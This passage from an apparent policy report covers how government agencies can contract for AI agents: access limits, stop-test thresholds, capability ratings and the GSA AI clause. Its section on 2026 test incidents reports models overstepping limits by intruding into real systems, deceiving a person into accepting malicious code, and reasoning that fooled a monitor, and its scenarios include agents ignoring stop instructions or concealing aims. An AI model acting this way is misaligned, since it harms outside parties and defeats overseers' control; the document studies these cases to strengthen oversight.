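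Stix and colleagues work through a similar example, an agent that manages email. They remove its internet access and let it archive messages instead of deleting them. They also suggest limiting it to one folder of files and showing it only the free hours in the calendar. Each restriction makes the agent a little less useful. They recommend repeating the exercise regularly and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the current one.

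An agency can do all this before anyone drafts a contract, without estimating a probability or knowing how the model works internally. But Stix and colleagues expect the approach to weaken over time, because competition will push organisations to grant more access, and future systems may persuade staff to widen it or find ways around the limits. Once a capable system has enough access, a malfunction or a misaligned goal could set off a loss of control. They conclude that this will probably happen eventually, since nobody can reduce the chance to zero. They give no rate, however, and "eventually" is too vague for a buyer. An event with a 0.1% chance each year takes nearly 700 years to become as likely as not, while one with a 20% chance takes about three.

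### Thresholds that set off a response

Limits on access reduce the harm an agent can do, but they don't tell staff when to tighten them. Developers of advanced AI face the same problem with their own models, and many have published policies on how they will respond to dangerous capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of these policies, which earned a median score of 18%. Their criteria come from an approach that Siméon Campos and colleagues adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It leads from a scenario to a safeguard in six steps:

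1. Describe how the threat would lead to harm.
2. Set a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the developer will accept.
3. Choose a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the level of risk.
4. Choose a key control indicator, a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works.
5. Pair two thresholds. If the risk indicator reaches one, the control indicator must reach the other, and the developer must explain why the remaining risk is then within the tolerance.
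6. If the safeguard falls short, pause development or deployment until it is good enough.

The pairing in step 5 is an if-then commitment. Mengesha and colleagues explain that this approach is appealing because a developer can decide in advance who will act and how, without having to predict when. The Thames planners used barrier closures in much the same way. But unlike barrier closures, which anyone can count, most of what an AI developer measures isn't visible to buyers.

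| Link in the chain | What the agency can observe |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | All of it, since researchers and governments publish scenarios |
| Developer's risk tolerance | Whatever the developer states, often in words such as "severe" or "acceptable" |
| Risk indicator for the model, such as its score on a test of evading oversight | Only the results that the developer or an outside tester releases |
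| Risk indicator in use, such as attempts to exceed permissions | Every attempt that the agency's own systems log |
| Control indicator at the developer, such as security against theft of the model | The developer's account of it |
| Control indicator in use, such as the time staff need to cut off access | The result of each drill |
| Decision to pause | The announcement, if there is one |

Developers' own thresholds can be hard to use from outside the company. In one of Stix and colleagues' examples, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Google DeepMind set one at the point where a model has helped AI progress accelerate substantially beyond its historical rate. A benefits agency can't measure whether a model has reached either threshold, and couldn't use the result to determine whether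 the agent will stop when told to.

Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. A developer's promised response may also be weak. According to Stelling and colleagues, most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, any slowdown depends on verifiable measures by its rivals. So an agency that plans to act only when the developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold could wait a long time.

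It can instead write commitments around the things it measures itself. Suppose staff regularly tell the agent to stop in the middle of a task and record whether it does anything further. With invented thresholds, the rule could be:

| Failures in the last 100 stop tests | Staff must be able to cut off access within | A caseworker approves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | Changes to payments |
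| 1 or 2 | 1 minute | Every change |
| 3 or more | The agent stays off | – |

The agent also stays off if staff miss the required time. The first column is the risk indicator, and the other two set the matching level of control. In the story, an agent that carried on after a stop instruction would have failed such a test, perhaps months earlier, if staff had checked every account.

An agent can pass every test and still ignore some stop instructions. One that ignores 3% of them has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. This estimate holds only if the agent behaves the same in tests as in ordinary work, which the system in Take-Off would not.

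### Capabilities that work in many scenarios

A threshold helps only if somebody can carry out the response. Mengesha and colleagues (August 2026) therefore start from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. Like robust decision making, their method is meant to find measures that work across many possible futures.

They first build a library of scenarios that differ as much as possible. The danger of choosing them informally is clear from an American precedent: 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the emergency agency FEMA used were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues instead define three yes-or-no axes for each class of threat and look for a scenario in every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For loss of control, the axes are:

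- whether a few organisations or many have the AI capability;
- whether the harm is tangible;
- whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly.

If several scenarios fit a combination, the paper uses the most severe one. The other classes are concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Four full classes would contain 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 or 29 (the paper gives both numbers).

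A capability is a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment", which means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters make three yes-or-no judgements and give two scores from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
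- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because nothing else could realistically take its place?
- **Effectiveness (E):** from negligible, at 1, to changing the course of the crisis, at 3.
- **Externalities (X):** from financial and operational costs only, at 1, to severe harm to others, at 3.

Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human existence. Raters go through the scenario in order and find the earliest moment when the measure is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the measure could reach its target. In the benefits story, staff can't cut off the second account until they know it exists, so the agency needs a way to detect unexpected activity before a fast cut-off is of any use.

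A decision rule then turns the ratings into priorities. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's condition:

score = number of scenarios that meet the condition ÷ number of scenarios

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 |
| Decisive only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 |
| Do no harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 |
| Worst case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 |

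The "no-regret" rule is looser than what the Thames planners meant by the term, because a capability can score well on it while being useless in several scenarios. An extremely expensive capability can also score well, since cost alone never raises X above 1.

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Under most rules, the two highest-ranked capabilities were joint action between countries and getting the responsible institutions to act. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which counts a capability only in scenarios where it would be enough to end the crisis. Coordination helped in almost every scenario but seldom met that condition. Mobilising institutions met it in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32%, more than any other capability.

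Mengesha and colleagues judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Up to 12 of the 13 were indispensable in a single loss-of-control scenario, so they infer that a government with only some of them may effectively have none. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few ratings. It also assumes that nothing could replace a missing capability, but in a real crisis people might find a poor substitute that still reduced the damage. They say their ranking is tentative, and it could change once somebody rates the other 52 capabilities.

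### When a purchasing body rates capabilities

An agency has far fewer powers than a state. A government might order a cloud company to shut down the computers running a dangerous model, while an agency can only disconnect its own systems from the model and use whatever rights its contract gives it. Many entries on a national list therefore do not apply to an agency, and others become smaller tasks. For instance, mobilising institutions becomes naming the person who may switch off the agent at night and knowing whom to call at the supplier.

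Whether a capability is deployable matters more to a buyer. A government can sometimes pass an emergency law, but an agency that finds out during an incident that it has no right to the supplier's logs will have to ask for them as a favour. Any capability that depends on the supplier's help should therefore count as not deployable until the contract secures that help. This gives the procurement officer a list of terms to negotiate before signing.

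The severity scale also has to start well below a national crisis, and the agency should add a rating for cost because its budget is limited. Externalities fall largely on the people who depend on the service. For example, suspending all benefit payments would quickly stop incorrect ones, but it might leave claimants unable to pay their rent.

With these changes, a small team could do a first version in an afternoon. The ratings below are hypothetical and leave out cost and necessity. All three capabilities apply in every scenario.

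| Capability | Agent malfunctions | Attacker hijacks agent | Agent conceals its aims | Model fails at many agencies | No-regret | Decisive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the agent's access | E3, X2 | E3, X2 | E1, X2 | E2, X2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Restore records from a separate backup | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Suspend all payments | E3, X3 | E3, X3 | E3, X3 | E3, X3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

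The cut-off scores 1 for concealed aims because staff wouldn't know they needed it. The backup helps in all four cases but never ends the incident by itself. An agency that could afford only one of them would have to choose between the rules, but most agencies would probably buy both.

The quality of the ratings depends on the expertise of the people who make them. If nobody on the team knows how an AI agent gets its access, the team may give the cut-off a 3 without noticing that it leaves some accounts open. Several agencies could share a library and a set of ratings, and each could then check the entries against its own systems.

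### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, incidents at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave researchers real cases to compare with the scenarios. Both organisations were testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems without authorisation. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, an internal research version, stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation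 despite clear evidence that they were real.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goal beyond the assigned task.

AISI had given its models internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a person into accepting malicious code, but the person refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

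The agents were trying to complete the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe they had to go beyond the exercise's scope to do so, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. In August, AISI was not yet certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the most serious attack.

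On Stix and colleagues' scale, all of these are almost certainly deviations. Neither organisation reported losses anywhere near $1.4 billion, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing the problem. But the scale measures the harm done, so a near miss ranks low however alarming the behaviour, and an agent that deceives a stranger falls in the same category as one that deletes the wrong file. AISI says that several cases narrowly avoided worse outcomes because of human vigilance. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and say that how to recognise them is an open question. A buyer who records incidents should therefore note what the agent tried to do as well as the harm it caused.

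The taxonomy also does not separately cover the time it takes to notice an incident. AISI's agents misbehaved for up to three days before an alert. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January but came to light only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it. Each incident was easy to stop once somebody knew about it. For the benefits agency, whose losses grow with every altered record, the delay in noticing could matter more than the five-minute cut-off.

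The incidents strongly support limiting access. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended, and AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each case. But Anthropic's incidents also show a weakness in working from a checklist. Everyone believed the models had no internet access, so anyone filling in a checklist beforehand would have written that. Before relying on a block, the agency itself needs to test it by trying to connect from the agent's account.

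They also suggest which indicators to trust. General monitoring, not designed for AI agents, alerted AISI's security staff to unusual data leaving their systems. Anthropic later tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event. These would have caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. So a buyer would do better to measure what an agent does, such as the connections it attempts, than how it explains itself.

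None of this shows how often an office agent would behave this way. The testers had told the models to carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The safeguards in one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The rates also vary between models. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An agency whose supplier changes the model during a contract should therefore repeat its stop tests, even if the new version is supposed to be safer.

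### What experts expect mitigations to achieve

Neither the incidents nor the three methods give a figure for how much controls reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The closest thing to one is a survey of expert opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had 272 participants and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025.

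The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They gave one estimate assuming no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the average estimates for some of the risks.

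| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Unsafe competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%. The experts therefore expected sensible measures to cut some of the largest risks by roughly half but still leave a great deal of danger.

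Mitigations predictably lowered the estimates, since anyone asked to rate a risk with and without safeguards is likely to give a lower number with them. The size of the reduction is more informative but hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations undefined, so one expert may have imagined a licensing law while another imagined better testing. They did not ask which measures would work. They also point out that higher initial estimates have more room to fall.

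The absolute figures may well be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and each rated only risks within their own expertise. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. A catastrophe in this survey can also be much smaller than human extinction. For example, a loss of $100 billion would score 75 on Stix and colleagues' scale, well within the bounded range. Readers also can't add up the 24 percentages to get an overall chance of catastrophe, because one event could belong to several of the risks.

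For most risks, the experts assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. A benefits agency is mainly a user. It can't treat the fall from 17% to 9% as the benefit of a cut-off switch, because that estimate covers everything that organisations and governments might do. To decide whether the switch is worth its price, the agency would have to estimate how many records the agent could damage before someone used the switch, and what each would cost to correct.

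## From a control to a contract requirement

The benefits agency can narrow its agent's database access itself. For other controls it depends on the supplier, who has to build the cut-off, hand over the agent's logs and warn the agency when the model changes. The supplier is obliged to do these things only if the contract requires them. Each requirement must state who has to act, what they have to do, by when, and what happens if they don't.

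### The four parts of a requirement

A drafter might write that "the system shall be safe". The table compares this wording with a fuller version of the cut-off requirement, which again uses invented figures.

| Part | "The system shall be safe" | A term the agency could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Obliged party | Nobody, since a system can't owe a duty | The supplier |
| Checkable act | None, since "safe" has no agreed test | Demonstrate on the agency's test system that staff can revoke all of the agent's access within five minutes |
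| Deadline | None | Before acceptance, and again before any new model version goes live |
| Consequence | Whatever a court might award | The agency may refuse the agent or the new version, and owes nothing for it until the demonstration succeeds |

"Safe" might mean that the agent never deletes a record by mistake, or only that it never causes serious harm. The agency and the supplier could sign in good faith and discover after an incident that they had meant different things. Anyone with a stopwatch can check whether the supplier has complied with the second term. But that term is much narrower, so the agency needs separate terms for logs, permissions and changes to the model.

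The verb matters too. Suppose the supplier works hard on the cut-off, but the demonstration takes eight minutes, longer than the contract allows. The supplier has failed if the contract reads "shall demonstrate", but may have done everything it promised if the contract reads "shall use reasonable efforts to demonstrate". Some contracts say "best efforts" instead, and American courts disagree on whether that demands more. Effort terms make sense where the outcome depends on another company. For example, a reseller can't stop a developer from retiring a model. But under these terms the agency has to argue about how hard the supplier tried, which is difficult to check from outside.

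The consequence has to be one the agency would actually use. Ending the contract is a severe penalty, but an agency that relies on the agent to pay benefits may hesitate for months to do it. It can refuse a new version or withhold a month's fee with far less disruption.

### From the March draft to the final clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA) spent much of 2026 writing a standard AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001. It published a first draft on 6 March for its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to insert the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities.

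Several terms of GSA's proposed AI clause would have helped with the hazards in the scenarios. *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, says contractors had to provide AI systems that officials could oversee, report security incidents within 72 hours, give advance notice of material changes and offer access to successor models. Subject to Inquiry (2026), a legal blog, adds that contractors had to preserve evidence for 90 days, and that the government could test a system against undisclosed benchmarks and suspend its use. Fox Rothschild (2026) notes that the contractor could also owe "reasonable decommissioning costs", which were not capped at that stage.

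Another term in the draft would have removed a safeguard by barring AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. Baker Botts, another law firm, read it as a ban on vendors' safety restrictions. The draft appeared shortly after the government broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. A model trained to refuse to write malware will also tend to refuse an attacker who has hijacked an agency's agent. Without such refusals, the agency would have had to rely more on its own access limits.

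Suppliers had little time to respond. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), published on 13 March, reported that only seven days remained for comments, though GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April. Companies on the Schedule would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place, according to Baker Botts.

After strong objections from industry, GSA rewrote the clause. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which opened a second round of comments on 17 June, limited the clause to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions to suppliers, including a cap on decommissioning costs, an exemption for trade secrets and a chance to correct a breach before the government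 ended the contract for cause. GSA also cut back a licence that would have let the government use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), the new draft no longer barred refusals based on the vendor's policies.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the June draft covered fewer kinds of AI but reached more companies. It reached the additional companies through flow-down, a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the terms would have reached developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain, including companies with no part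 in the main contract.

Most of the clause concerns data protection, but GSA also asked about model changes that could covertly affect outputs or decisions, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm that followed GSA's July listening session. That question is the part of the drafting history closest to the system in Take-Off, which hides its goals from its operators.

### Whether duties should follow the data

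GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported for the news site FedScoop that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

Some objectors said the clause gave companies duties they couldn't carry out. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't guarantee what the model's developer does. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such a developer may never learn that a contractor has used its model for a government agency.

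Nvidia executive Bruce Andrews summarized the company's proposed rule as "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause largely adopts this rule, since the flow-down now applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. This makes sense for privacy, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it.

The clause works less well when the hazard is the model's own behaviour. If an agent tends to evade shutdown, the developer is the company most likely to have seen it in testing. A developer that runs its model on its own servers for the agency will normally handle government data and so fall under the clause. But if a contractor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer doesn't handle the data and has no obligations to the agency. The suppliers were right that nobody can impose duties on a company with no contract. The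 agency can instead require the contractor to test the model itself, or choose a product whose developer will agree to the clause.

The loudest dispute was over bias. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the June draft turned these into contract terms. Parker Poe (2026) noted that the government would have judged compliance against its own benchmarks and disclosed them only if it took action against the contractor. GSA removed the list of principles from the final clause, but contractors must still provide related documentation on request.

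The government also keeps a right to check for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that nobody knows exactly what this phrase means. "The system shall be safe" has the same defect, and a duty to deliver a model "free of dangerous goals" would too, so buyers worried about catastrophe can't simply put their worry into legal language.

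### What the clause now requires

GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its codified regulations. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, explains how these work in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), a memo on the wider overhaul. Officers may use a new deviation immediately and must use it from its effective date, here 19 October. They may also add it to an existing contract, with appropriate consideration. The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA could therefore withdraw the clause as quickly as presidents withdrew the flood standard, although contracts already signed would keep it until the parties changed them.

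According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a Wiley alert from October 2026, the clause applies when the government buys an LLM, chatbot, agentic system, document tool or similar product in which the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply if the contractor uses LLMs only in its own internal systems, or if the product has LLM features that the government neither needs nor uses and that don't process government data. When it does apply, it overrides the supplier's conflicting terms, including those a user accepts by clicking.

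The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It shows compliance through its subcontracts, records of its checks, and signed statements from subcontractors that they meet the requirements. It need not pass on requirements about foreign ownership and origin for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the model. This exception does not cover open-weight models.

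Other duties have deadlines. The table draws on the Wiley alert, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary for private buyers.

| Event | What the contractor must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A material violation of the clause | Notify the contracting officer | 72 hours |
| A material change that weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, lowers performance or truthfulness, or increases bias | Notify the government, with the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm found | 7 calendar days after identifying the change |
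| The contractor replaces or discontinues a model | Use reasonable efforts to provide the successor alongside the old model | An overlap of at least 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one |
| An outside developer discontinues a model | Pass on the news, and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available | 5 business days after receiving the developer's notice |

The first two rows are the firmest because each requires a definite act within a set number of hours or days. But each applies only after a particular event. The 72 hours begin when a supplier violates the clause, for example by training its own models on government data without permission. If the benefits agent ignores a supervisor and carries on through a forgotten account, the supplier may have broken no term, and the 72 hours may never begin. The earlier drafts tied the 72 hours to incidents instead,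 which would have suited this scenario better if the agent's behavior counted as an incident.

The seven days start when the contractor identifies a harmful change. Suppose an update weakens an agent's guardrails on 1 March, the contractor notices on 21 March, and it notifies the agency on 28 March. If the agent alters 1,000 records a day, it has altered 27,000 by the time the contractor gives notice, which is still within the deadline. A contractor that doesn't look for such effects never has to report them. The June draft required 30 days' advance notice of planned material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Advance notice might have prevented the damage, whereas the seven-day notice mainly helps clean it up.

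The rule on outside developers works better, as a recent case shows. Zava reports that Anthropic told its customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a model on 30 November. A contractor bound by the clause would have had until 7 October to tell the agency, which would have left 54 days before the retirement. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the successor is available promptly. But Zava points out that the trial is of little use to an agency that has no tests ready.

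### The government's own rights

The government has two rights that don't depend on the supplier noticing anything. It can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. According to Zava, it may also test the live product in the same set-up that its staff use, and the contractor must use its best efforts to supply the necessary tools. An agency could therefore run its stop tests on the agent that handles its cases, rather than on a demonstration copy prepared by the supplier.

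It can also suspend use of the LLM "at any time". In June, GSA had proposed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which left room for dispute over whether there was an issue and when the supplier had fixed it. Under the final wording, an official who is worried about the agent can stop it without first proving a breach.

The table traces some of the main terms through the three versions.

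| Subject | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI capabilities in general | LLMs that process government data | LLMs that the government buys and that handle its data |
| Notice of changes | In advance | 30 days ahead for planned material changes | 7 days after identifying a harmful change |
| Suspension | Allowed | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

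The last row applies when the government ends a contract for cause and has to take the system out of service:

most the contractor owes for decommissioning = 0.25 × value of the affected order

For an order worth $2 million, the decommissioning cap is $500,000. If the clause applied to an order like the $1 deal for ChatGPT Enterprise, the cap would be 25 cents. An agency with a cheap and deeply embedded agent should therefore budget for removing it at its own expense. The cap doesn't settle who pays for the agency's hypothetical $40 million of wrong payments, because it covers only decommissioning.

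Suppliers may fear the False Claims Act more, because a contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a material breach can owe triple damages. Baker Botts notes that the White House budget office (OMB) has described compliance as "material to contract eligibility and payment". This gives suppliers a strong reason to take the firm duties seriously. The threat is weaker where the clause requires only reasonable efforts, because the government would have trouble proving that a supplier knew its efforts fell short.

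### Using the clause against severe hazards

GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect data and keep answers accurate, but several of its terms would also help in the long-range scenarios. The table pairs them with the hazards from earlier sections. The last column lists what an agency would need beyond the terms described so far.

| Hazard | Terms that would help | What the agency would still need |
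|---|---|---|
| The agent carries on after a stop instruction | Suspension at any time; records of the agent's actions | A cut-off that works on every account |
| An attacker hijacks the agent | Records of actions; notice of weaker guardrails | Word of similar attacks on other customers |
| A new version behaves worse than the old one | Overlap between versions; the agency's own tests | A right to refuse the new version |
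| The model conceals its aims | Tests on the live system | The developer's results from tests for deception |
| One model fails at many agencies at once | Suspension | A way to pay benefits without it |

The records of actions come from paragraph (f) of the clause, which Zava describes. A contractor that supplies an agentic system must provide, through a documented interface, a summary of the system's intermediate actions, the models and sources it used and any access by human reviewers. The summary is, in the paragraph's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That is a reasonable limit, since Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that actions are a better guide than explanations. A larger weakness is that the duty covers only what the system performs and records. If the supplier's software doesn't log a kind of action, the summary won't include it.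 If a required function is missing when the government awards the contract, the supplier may develop it on a best-efforts basis.

The deletion duty could also help with a problem in CyberChain Reaction, where the AI survives in backups after people have taken the affected systems offline, though GSA may not have had this use in mind. The contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned model weights, backups and copies, and document that it has done so. But the duty takes effect only when the contract ends, and it doesn't cover the developer's underlying model. For an emergency, the agency would need the right to require deletion on demand.

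The suspension right has a similar gap. It authorizes an official to stop the agent, but an agent with a forgotten password will keep working until somebody finds the account. None of the terms above requires the contractor to build and demonstrate a technical cut-off.

The most important gap is probably the lack of a required notice when a model becomes more capable. The seven-day notice covers only changes for the worse, such as weaker guardrails or less truthful answers. In Take-Off, the danger grows because the models get better. Suppose a new version scores higher on every accuracy test and can also get around access limits that stopped the old one. Unless its guardrails have also weakened, the contractor doesn't have to report anything under that term. The agency may get 15 or 30 days with the new version, but it will find the new ability only if it thinks to test for it.

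The programme office can use the technical specification to fill such gaps, for instance by requiring the supplier to repeat the access tests for every new version and deliver the results before the agency switches to it. It should first check whether the full clause already covers part of the gap, because overlapping duties with different deadlines can lead to disputes.

### Rules from OMB and Congress

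OMB's memoranda bind suppliers only indirectly, through the terms they direct agencies to put in contracts. The current memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22 (April 2025), directs agencies to keep suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to protect themselves against dependence on one supplier. Avoiding dependence matters in a future like the Transformation Economy, where two companies hold nearly all the market, because an agency that can move its data and prompts to another product can credibly threaten to leave.

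A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers the use of AI. For "high-impact" systems, which would probably include an agent that affects people's benefits, agencies must test before deployment, monitor the system and provide human oversight with suitable fail-safes. A fail-safe is similar to the cut-off in the example, but the duty to provide one falls on the agency, which still has to write a matching requirement into the supplier's contract.

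The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, made an early attempt to bring catastrophic risk into these rules. OMB asked the public in March 2024 how government could buy AI responsibly, and the institute responded in April. That autumn OMB issued M-24-18, which dealt largely with AI that affects people's rights or safety. About six months later, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-22, whose main subjects are competition, data rights and dependence on suppliers rather than catastrophic risk.

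Congress has been more concerned with the security of the models themselves. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering tampering, poisoned training data and theft. Protection against theft is relevant to severe scenarios because a stolen model can end up with people who remove its safeguards. The department may write the framework into its procurement rules, but the framework doesn't bind suppliers until it becomes a term in their contracts. Another section of the act creates a committee to study how AI may develop, including towards systems that match people across most tasks. The act treats this long-range forecasting and supplier security as separate tasks.

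### Standards and model clauses elsewhere

IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association, describes how a public body should run an AI purchase, from defining the problem to evaluating the supplier and product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. It would suit the American city staff who told Johnson and colleagues that they didn't know what to ask. Because it is a process standard, it still leaves each buyer to decide what level of performance to demand, which inexperienced buyers find the hardest part.

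British guidance is similar. The government's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement advise departments to start from the problem they want to solve, bring in people with different skills and avoid getting locked into one supplier. A February 2025 procurement policy note offers sample questions about whether bidders used AI to write their tenders and whether they will use it to deliver the service. The answers could help an officer spot AI that nobody had meant to buy, which is useful because much of it arrives as a new feature in existing software, but they wouldn't show how the AI behaves.

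The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI come closer to a finished contract. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the updated version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. Buyers can choose whether to attach them to their contracts. The full set follows the duties in the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to let a person interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure.

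The model clauses therefore set out who must act and, in general terms, what they must do. The buyer describes the specific measures in annexes and leaves matters such as payment and liability to the main contract. A benefits agency that used the clauses would have a legal basis for demanding a stop function, but it would still have to specify the five-minute limit, the accounts the function must reach and what the supplier forfeits if it fails.

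## Proof that a requirement has been met

The benefits agency can check a five-minute cut-off with a stopwatch. It is much harder to check how often the agent exceeds its permissions, or whether the developer has looked for hidden goals in the model. For such questions, the contract has to specify what evidence the supplier must provide. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

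| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses about rare, severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing material | What the product is meant to do | Nearly everything, since suppliers don't advertise failures |
| Structured self-report (answers to set questions) | Which hazards the supplier says it tested for, and the results it chooses to give | Failures the supplier didn't look for or left out |
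| Attestation (a signed statement that the supplier meets a requirement) | That the supplier will accept liability for a claim | Failures the person signing doesn't know about |
| Third-party assessment | Whether the supplier's evidence supports its claims | Anything the assessor couldn't see or has no method to measure |
| The buyer's own tests | How the agent behaves in the buyer's own set-up | Failures too rare to turn up in the trials, or that happen only outside tests |
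| Monitoring in use | What the agent does at work | Failures that haven't happened yet, and actions nobody logs |

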